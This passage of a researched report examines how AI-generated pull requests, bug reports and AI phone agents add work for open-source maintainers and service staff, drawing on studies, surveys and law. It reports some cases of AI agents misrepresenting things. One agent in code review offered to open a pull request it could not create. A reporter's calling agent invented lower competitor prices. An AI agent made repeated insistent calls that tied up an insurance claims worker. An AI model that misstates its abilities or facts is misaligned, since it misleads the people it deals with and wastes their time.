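The assumption that each report takes as long as before may be wrong. Working reproducers may have halved the time per report, or longer texts and arguments over severity may have doubled it. Stenberg's slides on daniel.haxx.se chart the hours between reports and the shares that were bugs, were confirmed by the team and were slop, but not how long people worked. In the bounty years, curl typically took 36 hours to confirm a vulnerability, but that includes nights and waiting for replies.

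To find out whether better reports save maintainers time, a few projects would have to log the minutes spent on each report, separating debunking, duplicates and repairs, and note whether the sender supplied a short summary, a working reproducer and a usable patch. If reports with all three took much less time than equally valid reports without them, more careful senders could still lighten the load considerably. If the time were about the same, only fewer reports or more maintainers would help.

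It is too late to log the hours maintainers spent on reports in 2025, but part of the comparison is still possible because curl publishes its HackerOne reports once it has closed them. A researcher could compare how many maintainers took part in each discussion, how many messages they wrote and how long they took to reach a verdict before and after March 2026.

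## Pull requests: what the measurements show about reviewers' work

curl's figures describe one project. Researchers can study pull requests across thousands of projects, because GitHub keeps a public record of who opened each request, what people wrote about it and whether the project merged it. The record doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Each study therefore uses something that GitHub does record, such as a label, a merge or a comment, as a stand-in for the reviewer's time.

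### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature and active repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Maintainers often rename or label pull requests they consider slop, so the researchers looked for terms such as "slop", "ai spam" and "rejected ai" in titles and labels. They found 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026 and removed 173 by hand, for instance because the word meant something else in that project, which left the 1,786 pull requests.

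The earliest dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were at most five a month. There were 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026, 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any, and the median among those had four or five. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291, which together make up 42% of the total.

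The median flagged pull request changed two files, added 33 lines and deleted two. Raskin and colleagues compared this with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, made before AI coding tools existed, and found the same median number of changed files. Two thirds of the flagged requests referred to an existing issue, so many senders were responding to something the project had asked for. Reviewers can't identify these requests by their size or by a missing link to an issue.

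Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests marked as slop and closed 1,748 without merging them, half of those within about six and a half hours. The mean time to close was 3.25 days because a few took much longer. In the 2014 study, projects merged about 85% of pull requests. Maintainers usually mark a request as slop because they are about to refuse it, so the difference is weak evidence about how useful AI-written changes are.

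The table gives the ten most common reasons that maintainers stated. A request can have more than one.

| Reason given by the maintainer | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | 100 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| It looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| The change had no value | 92 | 73 |
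| It broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| It duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| The change didn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

According to the paper's summary, most of these requests closed without a stated reason, but its table shows this for 439 of the 1,779 that were still online when the researchers read them, about one in four. Outside Transformers and Click, the share was about one in ten. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers stop explaining when they are tired, but a policy of not answering such requests would produce the same pattern.

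The reasons also take very different amounts of work to establish. A maintainer can see from the pull request page that an author has described no tests, but someone has to understand the problem and read the code to say that a change doesn't fix it.

The count is a minimum for the number of requests that maintainers regarded as slop. Many projects close such requests without a label, or use words the search didn't include, and the researchers had no way to estimate how many they missed. Seven requests also went offline between the search and the reading. The sample probably leans towards requests that were quick to review, since a maintainer who recognises slop in a minute can easily label it, while one who takes an hour to discover that a plausible change is wrong may record it only as wrong.

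Other errors may inflate the figures. Some flagged requests may be the work of inexperienced people who used no AI, and 117 carried the label only because they looked AI-generated. Part of the steep rise may come from the spread of the word "slop". A project that created the label in May 2026 would appear in the data as newly affected, even if it had received similar requests all winter.

### Merge rates in 2025

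*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last difficulty because it doesn't depend on labels. It covers about 1.2 million pull requests, which were all those submitted to 294 widely used projects from January 2023 to December 2025, except those from accounts marked as bots.

They then used a method called Bayesian structural time series to estimate what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed. The method uses the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 to estimate the usual level and how much it varies, projects that level into 2025, and compares the projection with what happened. If a project had merged about half of its pull requests every week for two years, the model would project about half for the third year, with a margin for ordinary variation. A fall to 40% that lasted all year would be well outside the margin and would count as a 20%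 fall relative to the projection.

| Pull requests from | Extra per week | Change in number | Change in share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed more than once | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| People who contributed once | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The study's best-known figure, 18%, is the relative drop in the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged. In absolute terms, the share fell by nine percentage points, from roughly 50% to roughly 40%. But these contributors sent only about 450 of the roughly 8,200 pull requests a week, so the drop implies about 50 more unmerged requests a week across all 294 projects, or one every five or six weeks for an average project.

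Nearly all of the extra pull requests came from people who had contributed before. This supports the commons argument that reviewers' work can grow through people they know and trust. The study gives little support to the idea that strangers were flooding projects in 2025, at least on average. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 a week in 2025. The rise of 181 equals about a third of the estimated excess for the whole sample. The company Elastic develops Kibana, so part of the rise may be paid staff producing more code.

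The percentages should be treated with some caution. The share merged fell by 3.5% in one group and 18.2% in the other but by only 1.1% overall, although the mix of the two groups hardly changed. These figures can't all be right if they measure the same thing. They probably disagree because the model projects each series separately, and the projections needn't be consistent.

Afroz and colleagues also had no comparison group, because there is no set of similar projects unaffected by AI tools. They couldn't see which pull requests involved AI, and they chose 2025 as the turning point because developers' complaints had piled up by then. Anything else that changed in 2025 would therefore look like an effect of AI. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but they did find one on issues,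 so the figures for issues are less trustworthy. Those figures also went against the researchers' expectations, with 8% fewer new issues than projected.

Some of the burden on reviewers doesn't appear in merge rates. The researchers read 119 emails from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. One mentor had enjoyed reviewing first attempts, even with their mistakes, because they came from someone trying to learn, and now felt the mentors were "doing free work for robots to validate their code". Another wrote that a patch used to show where its author was confused, and that a language model hides this confusion. Such a patch may take no longer to review than before, but the mentor can't see what to teach.

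### Comments during review

Review comments reflect reviewers' work more directly than merge rates, which record the outcome. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation concerns one block of changed code. AI reviewers started more than half of the conversations. People started the other 123,393, of which 116,874 were about code from human accounts and 6,519 were about code from agents' accounts.

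Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human code, which averaged 1.76 comments. That works out to about 1.97 comments for agents' code, or roughly one extra comment for every five conversations.

This count includes the agents' own replies. In two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, the agent answered at least once, so people wrote at most 1.3 comments per conversation on average. People wrote nearly all of the 1.76 comments per conversation about human code, but some came from the code's author, and the reviewer only had to read those. The 11.8% is therefore not evidence that reviewers wrote more. They may have written less and read more.

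Reviewers commented differently on agents' code than on human code. Zhong and colleagues had a language model sort the comments by purpose, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 383. In 31% of their comments on human code, reviewers tried to establish what the code was for or why the author had written it that way, compared with 17% for agents' code. Comments that only told the author what to do, without a question or a criticism, made up 12% of those on human code and 33% of those on agents' code. Reviewers seem to treat an agent's pull request more as something to direct than as somebody's work to discuss.

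Directing an agent can also be slow. In a 16-turn conversation on a project called Agoric, a reviewer asked the agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed and offered to create it, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create pull requests. The reviewer replied that the agent should have said so before offering. This took up a maintainer's time because the agent had mispredicted its own abilities, whether or not anything was wrong with its code.

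After the reviewer's first comments, 47.6% of conversations about human code ended with a related change that stayed in the merged version, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. The lower figure doesn't mean that reviewers' advice to agents was mostly wasted, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with a reply from the agent. Among those that did end after the first comments, about half led to a change, much as with human code.

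Zhong and colleagues recognised agents only by their account names, so they counted AI-generated code as human when a person submitted it from their own account. The human group must contain a good deal of AI code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers about 33,600 agent-written pull requests. For 84% of them, GitHub showed either no review or only reviews by AI agents. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent. As the paper points out, the absence of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody looked, because maintainers can read a change and merge or close it without writing anything. Some of these requests may also come from people using agents on their own projects, where there is no second person to review the work.

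*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar results for about 2,100 repositories belonging to AI developers and other large organisations. People other than the author reviewed pull requests with detectable AI use less often than the rest, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few people who send very many requests account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share of pull requests reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined.

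AI-written code gets less recorded review activity overall, but conversations run slightly longer once a person starts one. The lower activity may mean that reviewers have less to do, or that they have given up on checking everything.

### What maintainers estimate

Maintainers' survey answers are much gloomier than the traces. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), published in October 2026 by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, reports a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality and AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%. Among maintainers of these larger projects, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern.

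Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, notes that the survey shows the most slop, the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews on large projects, although a large project might be expected to spread the load over more reviewers. This fits the concentration that Raskin and colleagues found. A merged change looks best on a profile when the project is well known.

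ITmedia's *PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, adds that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, had seen more contributions since generative AI became widespread. Like the survey by Rahman and colleagues, this one relies on people's accounts of their own work.

These surveys may overstate the problem. The Linux Foundation recruited at least some of its respondents through an open invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, which asked people to share their experience. Maintainers who had recently dealt with many bad submissions had more reason to accept than those who had noticed none. The 25% is also an estimate from memory, and people remember the requests that annoyed them. Maintainers may never learn that AI wrote a good change, so the AI-written changes they recognise are disproportionately the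 bad ones.

Reports of the result also differ in wording. Carter describes the 25% as low-quality, AI-generated submissions, while Zorz writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good AI work and bad human work. Questions put only to maintainers of large projects had a small sample. Even if half of the 234 respondents maintained large projects, the 64% would have a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way.

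By a rough comparison, survey estimates of slop far exceed the number of pull requests labeled as slop. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025. If a quarter had been slop, that would have been nearly 9,000 a month. Raskin and colleagues found only 342 labeled as slop in the worst month, across 10,000 projects. The periods and projects differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 25 times. Maintainers evidently either label only a small part of what they consider slop or greatly overestimate how much they receive, and probably both.

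Rémi Verschelde is a leading maintainer of Godot, a free program for making video games. In February 2026 he wrote on Bluesky that AI slop pull requests were "increasingly draining and demoralizing" for the project's maintainers. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an AI-written summary of press coverage, *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout*, which mentions severe exhaustion, wasted reviewing time and calls for stricter rules.

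Verschelde did not give a number of hours, and hours might not capture what he was describing. A volunteer may be more willing to review again next week after an evening spent helping a newcomer fix a flawed patch than after half an hour of closing generated requests. If maintainers burn out and leave, the project loses their future reviews, which would be a far larger loss than the minutes they spent on slop.

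### Evidence that AI also saves work

The Linux Foundation survey also found time savings, which its press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, reports first. According to ITmedia, respondents estimated that AI saved 52% of the time needed to write code and 19% of the time spent discussing proposals. Zorz puts the saving on review at more than 40%. Many respondents said they spent the time they gained on cleaning up old code (66%) or on new features (63%). The savings were smaller on harder work, and 21% said that AI slows them down on the most complex tasks.

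If reviews took 40% less time, a team could handle two thirds more pull requests without working longer. Afroz and colleagues estimated an increase of only 7% for 2025, so the reviewing load should have fallen sharply. Yet most maintainers of large projects said that reviews had become longer. Some of the conflict may arise because the answers describe different things, since a "review cycle" includes days when nobody is working on the request, and respondents who reported savings may have meant checking their own generated code. The savings are also guesses made from memory by people who had chosen to use the tools, and are no more reliable than the guesses about slop.

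In the survey, 61% of contributors said they go through AI-generated code in detail and test it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. People who send junk seldom answer Linux Foundation surveys, and those who do have a reason to present themselves well. But even if every answer was honest, the maintainers could still be right, because a few careless contributors can send a large share of the pull requests. If 95 of 100 contributors are careful and send one pull request each, while the other five send six unchecked ones each, then 30 of the 125 requests, or 24%, are unchecked.

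This possibility favors the careless-sender view, because a small number of people could be causing a large share of the work. Raskin and colleagues' data only partly support the possibility. One author had opened 52 flagged requests, but the median author had opened one.

In the survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that generative AI lowers the barrier to contributing. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) also says that AI helps people understand unfamiliar code and make their first contribution sooner. But it acknowledges that some contributions would take longer to incorporate than maintainers would need to write the fix themselves.

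It is less clear whether more newcomers succeed. In data from Afroz and colleagues, one-time contributors sent about 25 more pull requests a week than expected in 2025, and projects merged nearly 30 fewer. But anyone whose first change went well and who then sent a second no longer counts as a one-time contributor, so these figures may leave out the newcomers whom AI helped most. Newcomers could also need more help later. In the survey, 46% of maintainers expected AI to increase the need to mentor new contributors, and 32% expected it to reduce that need.

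In a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts projects such as Kubernetes, over a quarter of maintainers preferred to ask contributors to improve AI-generated code, and very few automatically rejected work they suspected was AI-generated (CNCF, 2026). The maintainers also worried about a flood of low-effort pull requests. Asking for improvements is kinder to the contributor than refusing, but it usually takes the reviewer longer, because someone has to read the revised pull request.

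### The missing minutes

None of these studies measured how many minutes a reviewer spent on a pull request. GitHub's public record shows when a request was opened and closed and when each comment was posted, but not how long anyone spent reading. A request that closed after six hours may have had only two minutes of review. A maintainer may also read a change for an hour, decide it is too risky and close it without commenting, which looks the same in the record as rejecting it at a glance.

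The same data are therefore consistent with very different workloads. Reviewers would have spent less than six hours on the 335 requests flagged in July 2026 if each took one minute, but 335 hours if each took an hour.

The uncertainty about how long each pull request takes to review matters more than the growth in their number. If a maintainer spends 20 hours a week on review, a 7% increase in pull requests adds less than an hour and a half, provided each takes as long as before. If each also takes a fifth longer, because the reviewer can no longer assume that the author understood the change, the increase is more than five and a half hours. If AI tools instead cut the time for each by 40%, as survey respondents claim, the weekly total falls by about seven hours. Researchers have estimated the 7% from 1.2 million pull requests, but their only evidence on the time per request is what people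 remember.

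## Phone calls and support tickets: a load on staff or help for customers

Phone systems record how long each call occupies the person who answers it, whereas GitHub doesn't record how long a reviewer spends reading. Contact centres seldom publish those call records, and the public evidence on calls made by AI agents comes mostly from a few workers, users pleased with a result, and companies that sell calling agents or protection against them.

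People who have AI agents call companies for them have a defence that people who send AI-generated bug reports usually lack. A company may owe a customer a refund and may have made its phone line so slow that she gives up. On one view, using an agent only responds in kind to a company that automated its customer service years ago. On another, the agent takes time from a worker who isn't responsible for the slow line.

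### Who sends the calls

In most of the documented cases, a person or firm gave the agent a task and the agent handled the conversation. Google's agent calls shops, restaurants and tradespeople for users. Google monitors and records these calls, and places them throughout the United States except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Its help page doesn't give the words that staff hear when they pick up. After a business opts out, a Google employee may still phone occasionally to confirm its details. Google also calls companies to map their phone menus, and a business that wants those calls to stop has to leave a voicemail on a separate number.

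CXM's *Google's AI Is Phoning Businesses for Pricing and Many Aren't Answering* reports an analysis of Google's AI calls by Invoca, which sells software for analysing phone calls. The number of calls rose by 162% in October 2025 and by 324% in November, which makes November's total about eleven times September's, though from a low base. Businesses left 26% of the calls unanswered, and 48% of the answered ones produced no price. Out of 100 calls, about 38 got the customer a price and about 36 took up staff time without producing one. Many staff said they couldn't give an estimate without a visit, especially in trades such as plumbing and pest control. CXM treats the missed calls as lost customers, but a plumber who can't price a job over the phone loses little by not answering.

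Since early November 2026, paying subscribers to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, have been able to use it to phone US businesses. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026), the user states a request, and the bot dials, navigates the phone menu and talks to the representative while the user follows a live transcript. If the representative asks for something the bot doesn't know, the user types the answer and the bot passes it on. Peter Yang, who makes technology videos, had it call Comcast, his internet provider. In about 25 minutes it turned down three sales offers, cited a competitor's lower price and cut his bill from $84 to $45 a month on a faster plan. It asked for his approval before accepting.

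Firms also use AI agents to phone other firms. SuperDial's agents call US health insurers for the teams that handle clinics' billing, to ask whether a treatment is covered or what has happened to a claim. In a press release carried by Business News This Week, the company reports more than 10 million calls. It says calls for successful requests average about 4 minutes when the insurer's automated line answers and 17 minutes or more when the agent reaches a person. The release doesn't separate time on hold from time in conversation, so the insurer's employee may have spent far less than 17 minutes. It also doesn't give the share of calls that reached an employee. If a tenth did, and each conversation lasted ten minutes, insurers' employees would have spent about 167,000 hours on them, or a year's work for some 80 people.

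Most of that work probably isn't new, because a clerk at the clinic would have made the same call. The clinic saves the clerk's time, but the insurer's employee talks to the software for as long as she used to talk to the clerk. SuperDial's chief executive, Sam Schwager, thinks many of the calls shouldn't happen at all, since the answers are already on a screen somewhere, and says the goal is to have fewer exchanges rather than faster ones.

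### The case for sending an agent

In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a reporter says she made the agent because she kept putting off a call about her bill, which had risen by about $15 a month, or $180 a year. She knew a call might lower it, but hold times and automated voices had worn her out.

Many customers share her frustration. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half said they try to get round a company's chatbot. Of those, about 44% shout "human" or "person" at it. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells service bots, so it had little reason to exaggerate people's dislike of them, though it may have wanted to make rival products look bad. In a 2024 Gartner survey cited by Communications of the ACM, 64% of customers said they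 would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and their top concern was the difficulty of reaching a person. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service* (2026), a post on a Bucknell University blog, blames the vendors who market "obstructive AI" to companies.

Apart from any savings on staff, a slow phone line can save a company money by deterring customers from claiming refunds. Suppose a shop owes each of 100 customers $20, and getting it takes 45 minutes on hold and a five-minute conversation. If only 20 customers persist, the shop pays out $400, keeps the $1,600 it owes the others, and spends 100 minutes of staff time. If AI agents did the waiting, all 100 customers would claim, and the shop would pay $2,000 and spend 500 minutes. The extra 400 minutes are a real load on its staff, but the shop caused them, and it could avoid all 500 by sending the refunds without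 requiring a call.

The effort of writing a good bug report used to discourage people who had nothing to report. Waiting on hold instead discourages people with little free time or patience, whether or not the company owes them money, so less is lost when a tool removes the wait.

Not every call is a claim for redress. Yang's saving comes to $468 a year, but Comcast hadn't wronged him, and the company lost what he gained. If most customers used an agent to haggle, a company could stop offering discounts or raise its ordinary price, and customers without an agent would pay more. The reporter's own agent made up lower prices from competitors but got no discount. The argument also doesn't cover the plumber, who never made anybody wait.

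Kim (2026), in *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, describes a Korean recruiter who texted applicants about their interviews and that afternoon got a call from one applicant's AI assistant, asking whether the time could change. The call was short and useful, and the recruiter agreed to be flexible. But the recruiter felt that the applicant hadn't made the effort to call personally, and came away with a poor impression. Some people who commented on the recruiter's post thought employers would have to get used to such calls.

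### What workers describe

The most detailed account from a worker comes from a 2026 Business Insider report, which the Greek news site Newmoney retells in two articles. A woman in the claims department of a Californian insurer gets several calls per shift from the same AI agent, which works for an accident law firm. She has to find out details such as whether the airbags opened, whether the driver was working for Uber, and which garage the client prefers. The agent doesn't have all the answers. It becomes more insistent, repeats that it has already said it doesn't know, and asks to stay on the line until a colleague joins, but no colleague ever does.

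Her employer's rules require her to stay on the line as long as the AI agent responds, which can take about five minutes, according to Newmoney's second article. The insurer also uses AI software to score its workers' empathy, and it lowers her score for not being helpful enough to the agent. She often corrects these scores by hand because she thinks it unreasonable to treat a machine like a person. The two articles differ on who was asking the questions. In the second, the worker asks them, which makes more sense because a claims department needs these facts to open a case.

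The law firm and the insurer share responsibility for those five minutes. The law firm sent an agent without the facts it needed, much as a careless reporter sends a bug report without a way to reproduce the bug. An agent with the client's answers could finish in one call. The insurer wrote the rule that keeps her on the line and chose software that scores how polite she is to a machine.

The second worker in the report handles customers who want to leave a large credit card company, and she finds calls from AI fairly rare. One AI caller asked how it could reach a representative like her, and she suspects it was trying to map the company's phone system. Her employer doesn't allow staff to ask callers outright whether they are AI, but she can usually tell from a flat voice and a slight pause before each answer. Only the cardholder can cancel a card, so an AI agent that calls to do it wastes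 her time, and the customer still has to phone.

Other accounts come from TTEC, a company that runs contact centres for large businesses. In 1to1 Media's *AI is calling. How do you answer?*, TTEC's Alfredo Rizzo describes an agent that phoned a financial company to settle a customer's loan. It answered security questions for two minutes. The worker was unsure whether to serve it but negotiated with it for 20 minutes. The agent got the settlement reduced and persuaded the company not to refer the customer to the credit bureaus. Rizzo's colleague JB Bednar heard a recording in which the agent asked for a supervisor after the worker began to resist. CX Today's *The Inversion* describes a similar call, perhaps the same one, in which a large US bank first dealt with an agent from Kickoff, a debt advice service. A TTEC Digital executive said the worker "didn't know what to do".

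TTEC sells advice on handling these calls, so it benefits if they sound alarming. But its stories are specific. The loan call looks like a success for the customer and perhaps for the lender, which now has a payment plan.

The length of such calls matters to workers because many contact centres measure average handle time, the average time a worker spends on a call. TechTarget's *AI should remove friction, not agents, from contact centers* reports that after one centre adopted AI tools, its average fell by 45 seconds and workers could take 27% more calls. If the shorter calls alone explain the increase, the average fell from about three and a half minutes to two and three quarters. At that centre, a 20-minute negotiation would take as long as seven ordinary calls, and the claims worker's five minutes nearly as long as two. A human customer might also have needed 20 minutes to settle a loan,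 and Rizzo doesn't give a comparison.

Some callers mistake human staff for AI. In Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, a support worker says that customers "just end up yelling at me and hanging up".

### What extra calls do to a queue

A few more calls can make a phone queue much longer. Contact centres have long used Erlang's formula to plan staffing. For a centre with 20 workers and 200 calls an hour, lasting five minutes on average, the formula gives an average wait of about 30 seconds. The table shows what happens if AI agents add 20 calls an hour, and if the company then hires two more people.

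| | Calls per hour | Workers | Average wait | Free time per worker per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 20 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| With agents' calls | 220 | 20 | 1 minute 50 seconds | 5 minutes |
| With two more workers | 220 | 22 | 26 seconds | 10 minutes |

When calls increase by 10%, the wait more than triples and workers have half as much time between calls. People who phone for themselves do most of the extra waiting. Unlike an open-source project, a company can usually undo this by hiring, because training someone to answer billing questions takes weeks rather than years.

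The formula assumes that nobody hangs up, but people do when the wait gets too long, which keeps the queue from growing further. Agents don't get tired of waiting. The Business Insider reporter noticed that hers would have stayed on the line indefinitely, and she stopped it after five minutes. As more callers send agents, fewer of them give up, and a company that relied on people hanging up to shorten its queue would have to answer everyone or find another way to turn callers away.

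All this depends on whether the 20 calls are additional. If agents make only calls that people would have made anyway, the case in the middle row of the table never occurs. Most of SuperDial's calls are probably of this type. The reporter's call was additional, since she had been avoiding it. Daniel O'Sullivan, an analyst at Gartner, told her that companies may get more calls as it becomes easier to deal with small billing problems.

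Failed calls also add to the total. Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo, and Meghan Joyce, who both run companies that make digital assistants, say that agents can't yet complete phone tasks reliably (Syzov, 2026, *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, citing CNBC). Their companies pass difficult tasks to human contractors, so they have a reason to stress the agents' failures. A commenter in Kim's article told an assistant that its owner had to call personally for privacy reasons. The assistant asked what it could find out without personal data, then kept repeating its questions.

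### How many calls there are

Gartner (2023) forecast that "machine customers" would make 20% of incoming customer service contacts by 2026. Reports from 2026 suggest a much lower figure for phone calls. According to Newmoney, AI agents make only a small share of calls, though their number is growing fast. TTEC first noticed odd-sounding callers about 18 months earlier. Many of the AI calls it handles still come from businesses, such as a small medical practice asking an insurer to approve a procedure. Agents that work directly for consumers call less often.

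UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reports that call-centre workers around the world handle billions of enquiries a year. Even if "billions" means only two billion, all the calls SuperDial has ever made equal half a percent of one year's enquiries, and many of those calls never reached a person.

Phone calls alone can't refute Gartner's forecast, because Gartner also counted smart devices that report their own faults and expected machines to use chat first. The published reports don't contain a measured share of machine contacts for any channel. *When AI agents act on behalf of customers* (Stošić, 2026) cites a Gartner survey from July 2026 in which 58% of customers who use generative AI had used it to complete a task for them. That task could have been anything from writing a letter to cancelling a contract, and the 58% is a share of people, not of contacts. In the 2025 Business Insider article,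 an IBM executive spoke of "a surge" in AI voice agents calling support lines, and the head of ValidSoft spoke of rising call volumes. Neither gave a number, and both had a stake in companies that detect fake voices.

### Support tickets

There is even less evidence on support tickets. Companies' help desks are private, unlike public pull requests on GitHub, so researchers can't search them for complaints as Raskin and colleagues searched for slop. A written complaint also lacks the flat voice and the pause that help phone staff recognise an AI agent.

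Avaya's *The Customer Agent Stampede* reports that 48% of survey respondents would most likely let a personal AI assistant check the status of an order or request, and 39% would let it wait on hold or navigate a service system. About 40% were comfortable with an assistant using their account details to contact a company's AI if it took only actions they had approved, while 42% were not. Avaya sells contact-centre software, and it acknowledges that the figures show what people say they would do rather than what they have done.

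Avaya is concerned about many AI agents asking the same thing at once. In its example, a delivery is late and 10,000 agents each check on it six times in an hour, which produces 60,000 requests from 10,000 customers. Avaya calls this a planning scenario and says the evidence doesn't establish how often such surges happen. If the company's software answers, the requests use some computing. If one request in a hundred reached a person and took three minutes, the surge would need 30 people for the whole hour.

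Avaya notes that repeated requests may also point to a fault on the company's side, such as an outdated tracking page. An agent that found a new delivery date there would have no reason to write. The redress argument applies to tickets as well as calls, but agents could easily undermine it by asking too often. If a company has promised an answer within two days, an agent that asks again after an hour only makes the queue longer for everyone.

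### Who answers for a call in the United States

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act is the main federal law on automated calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. According to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), callers need the recipient's prior express consent to use such a voice in calls to home lines, with some exceptions, and in non-emergency calls to mobile phones or emergency lines.

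The rules depend on whether the call goes to a mobile, home or business line and on whether it is selling something, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act therefore seems to protect a plumber who takes customers' calls on a mobile better than it protects a worker on Comcast's service line, though it isn't obvious whether the plumber consents by advertising the number. National Mortgage News' *Could your artificial intelligence-powered voice agents break the law* puts the penalty at $500 per violation, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully, so one unlawful call could cost a user more than Yang saved in a year.

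Grok Bot's makers have tried to settle liability by contract. Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the user is the "caller of record" and is solely responsible for the bot's calls, including their legality. The user may call only people who have agreed to hear from the bot, and must compensate the provider for any claims that arise. Taken literally, the consent condition would rule out much of what users praise the bot for. Yang, for example, presumably didn't get Comcast's consent beforehand. Subscribers also agree to accept calls from other subscribers' bots.

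Hembree (2026) points out in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* that the contract doesn't bind the courts. Retell AI, which sells voice agents, argues in *The 2026 TCPA Compliance Playbook for Voice AI Outbound* (2026) that whoever a call is made for is liable, whichever vendor dialled. It cites a February 2026 lawsuit against the lender Mortgage One Funding over calls by its vendors and agents as well as its own. By contrast, National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) describes a complaint that would also hold OpenAI and Twilio, which provides messaging services, liable for automated texts that users started. Both suits concern businesses that contacted consumers, and a customer's agent that phones a business may raise other questions.

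The FCC proposed further rules for AI-generated calls in August 2024. The privacy group EPIC (2024) told the FCC that calls are likely to deceive or confuse people if the AI holds a conversation or clones someone's voice to hide who is calling. By May 2026 the FCC had not made the proposal binding, according to Shankaran (2026), whose company sells voice agents. Grok Bot must already announce itself as a virtual assistant, and users can't switch the announcement off. The announcement helps staff know what they are talking to, but it doesn't limit how long a lawful call can last.

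### Service staff compared with maintainers

Unlike most maintainers, contact-centre workers are paid for the time they spend dealing with AI agents. Their employer bears the expense and often also designed the queue. This strengthens the redress argument against the company, but it doesn't help the worker. She earns the same whether the caller is a person or a machine, but machine callers leave her less time between calls, raise her average handle time, and make the next customer wait longer, which may make that customer angrier.

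| | Maintainer | Contact-centre worker | Owner of a small business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the time | Often none | Wages | Only if the call brings in a sale |
| Freedom to refuse | Wide, except for serious security flaws | Little, because the employer decides | Wide, at the risk of losing a customer |
| Measured on speed | Rarely | Often | No |
| Who can add people | The project, if someone volunteers or pays | The employer | The owner |
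| Record of the load | Mostly public | Held by the employer | Usually none |

Small business owners are in a position more like that of open-source maintainers than of contact-centre workers. They have no department to handle calls and, unlike the shop in the refund example, often haven't given the caller anything to complain about. Hembree, who writes for a local news site in Kentucky, expects that a national company might welcome automated negotiations that lower its costs, while an owner who answers the phone in person might react quite differently.

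Staff may also soon have less warning that a caller is an AI agent. TTEC's systems flag AI agents partly because they don't call from the number on the customer's account. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026) reports that Grok Bot began placing calls from users' verified numbers in December 2026. The same update requires users to approve each call before it starts, so a person still decides whether the call is worth making.

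Stenberg could close a false report as soon as he recognised it, but the claims worker has to wait for the law firm's agent to hang up, even though she recognises it several times a shift. Most of TTEC's clients have told their staff to serve such callers with caution. Employers decide whether workers may end pointless calls, and they could change their rules without waiting for the law or for better agents.

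## What recipients and platforms do: closing, screening, charging and automating

The claims worker needs her employer's permission to hang up on an agent, but open-source maintainers can turn submissions away whenever they choose. Some projects have stopped taking outside code, and many more now set conditions for it. Maintainers and platforms are also trying ways to charge senders and handing part of the reviewing to software. All of these measures save someone time, but most of them cost someone else money, give them extra work or take away their chance to contribute.

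### Closing the door to outside code

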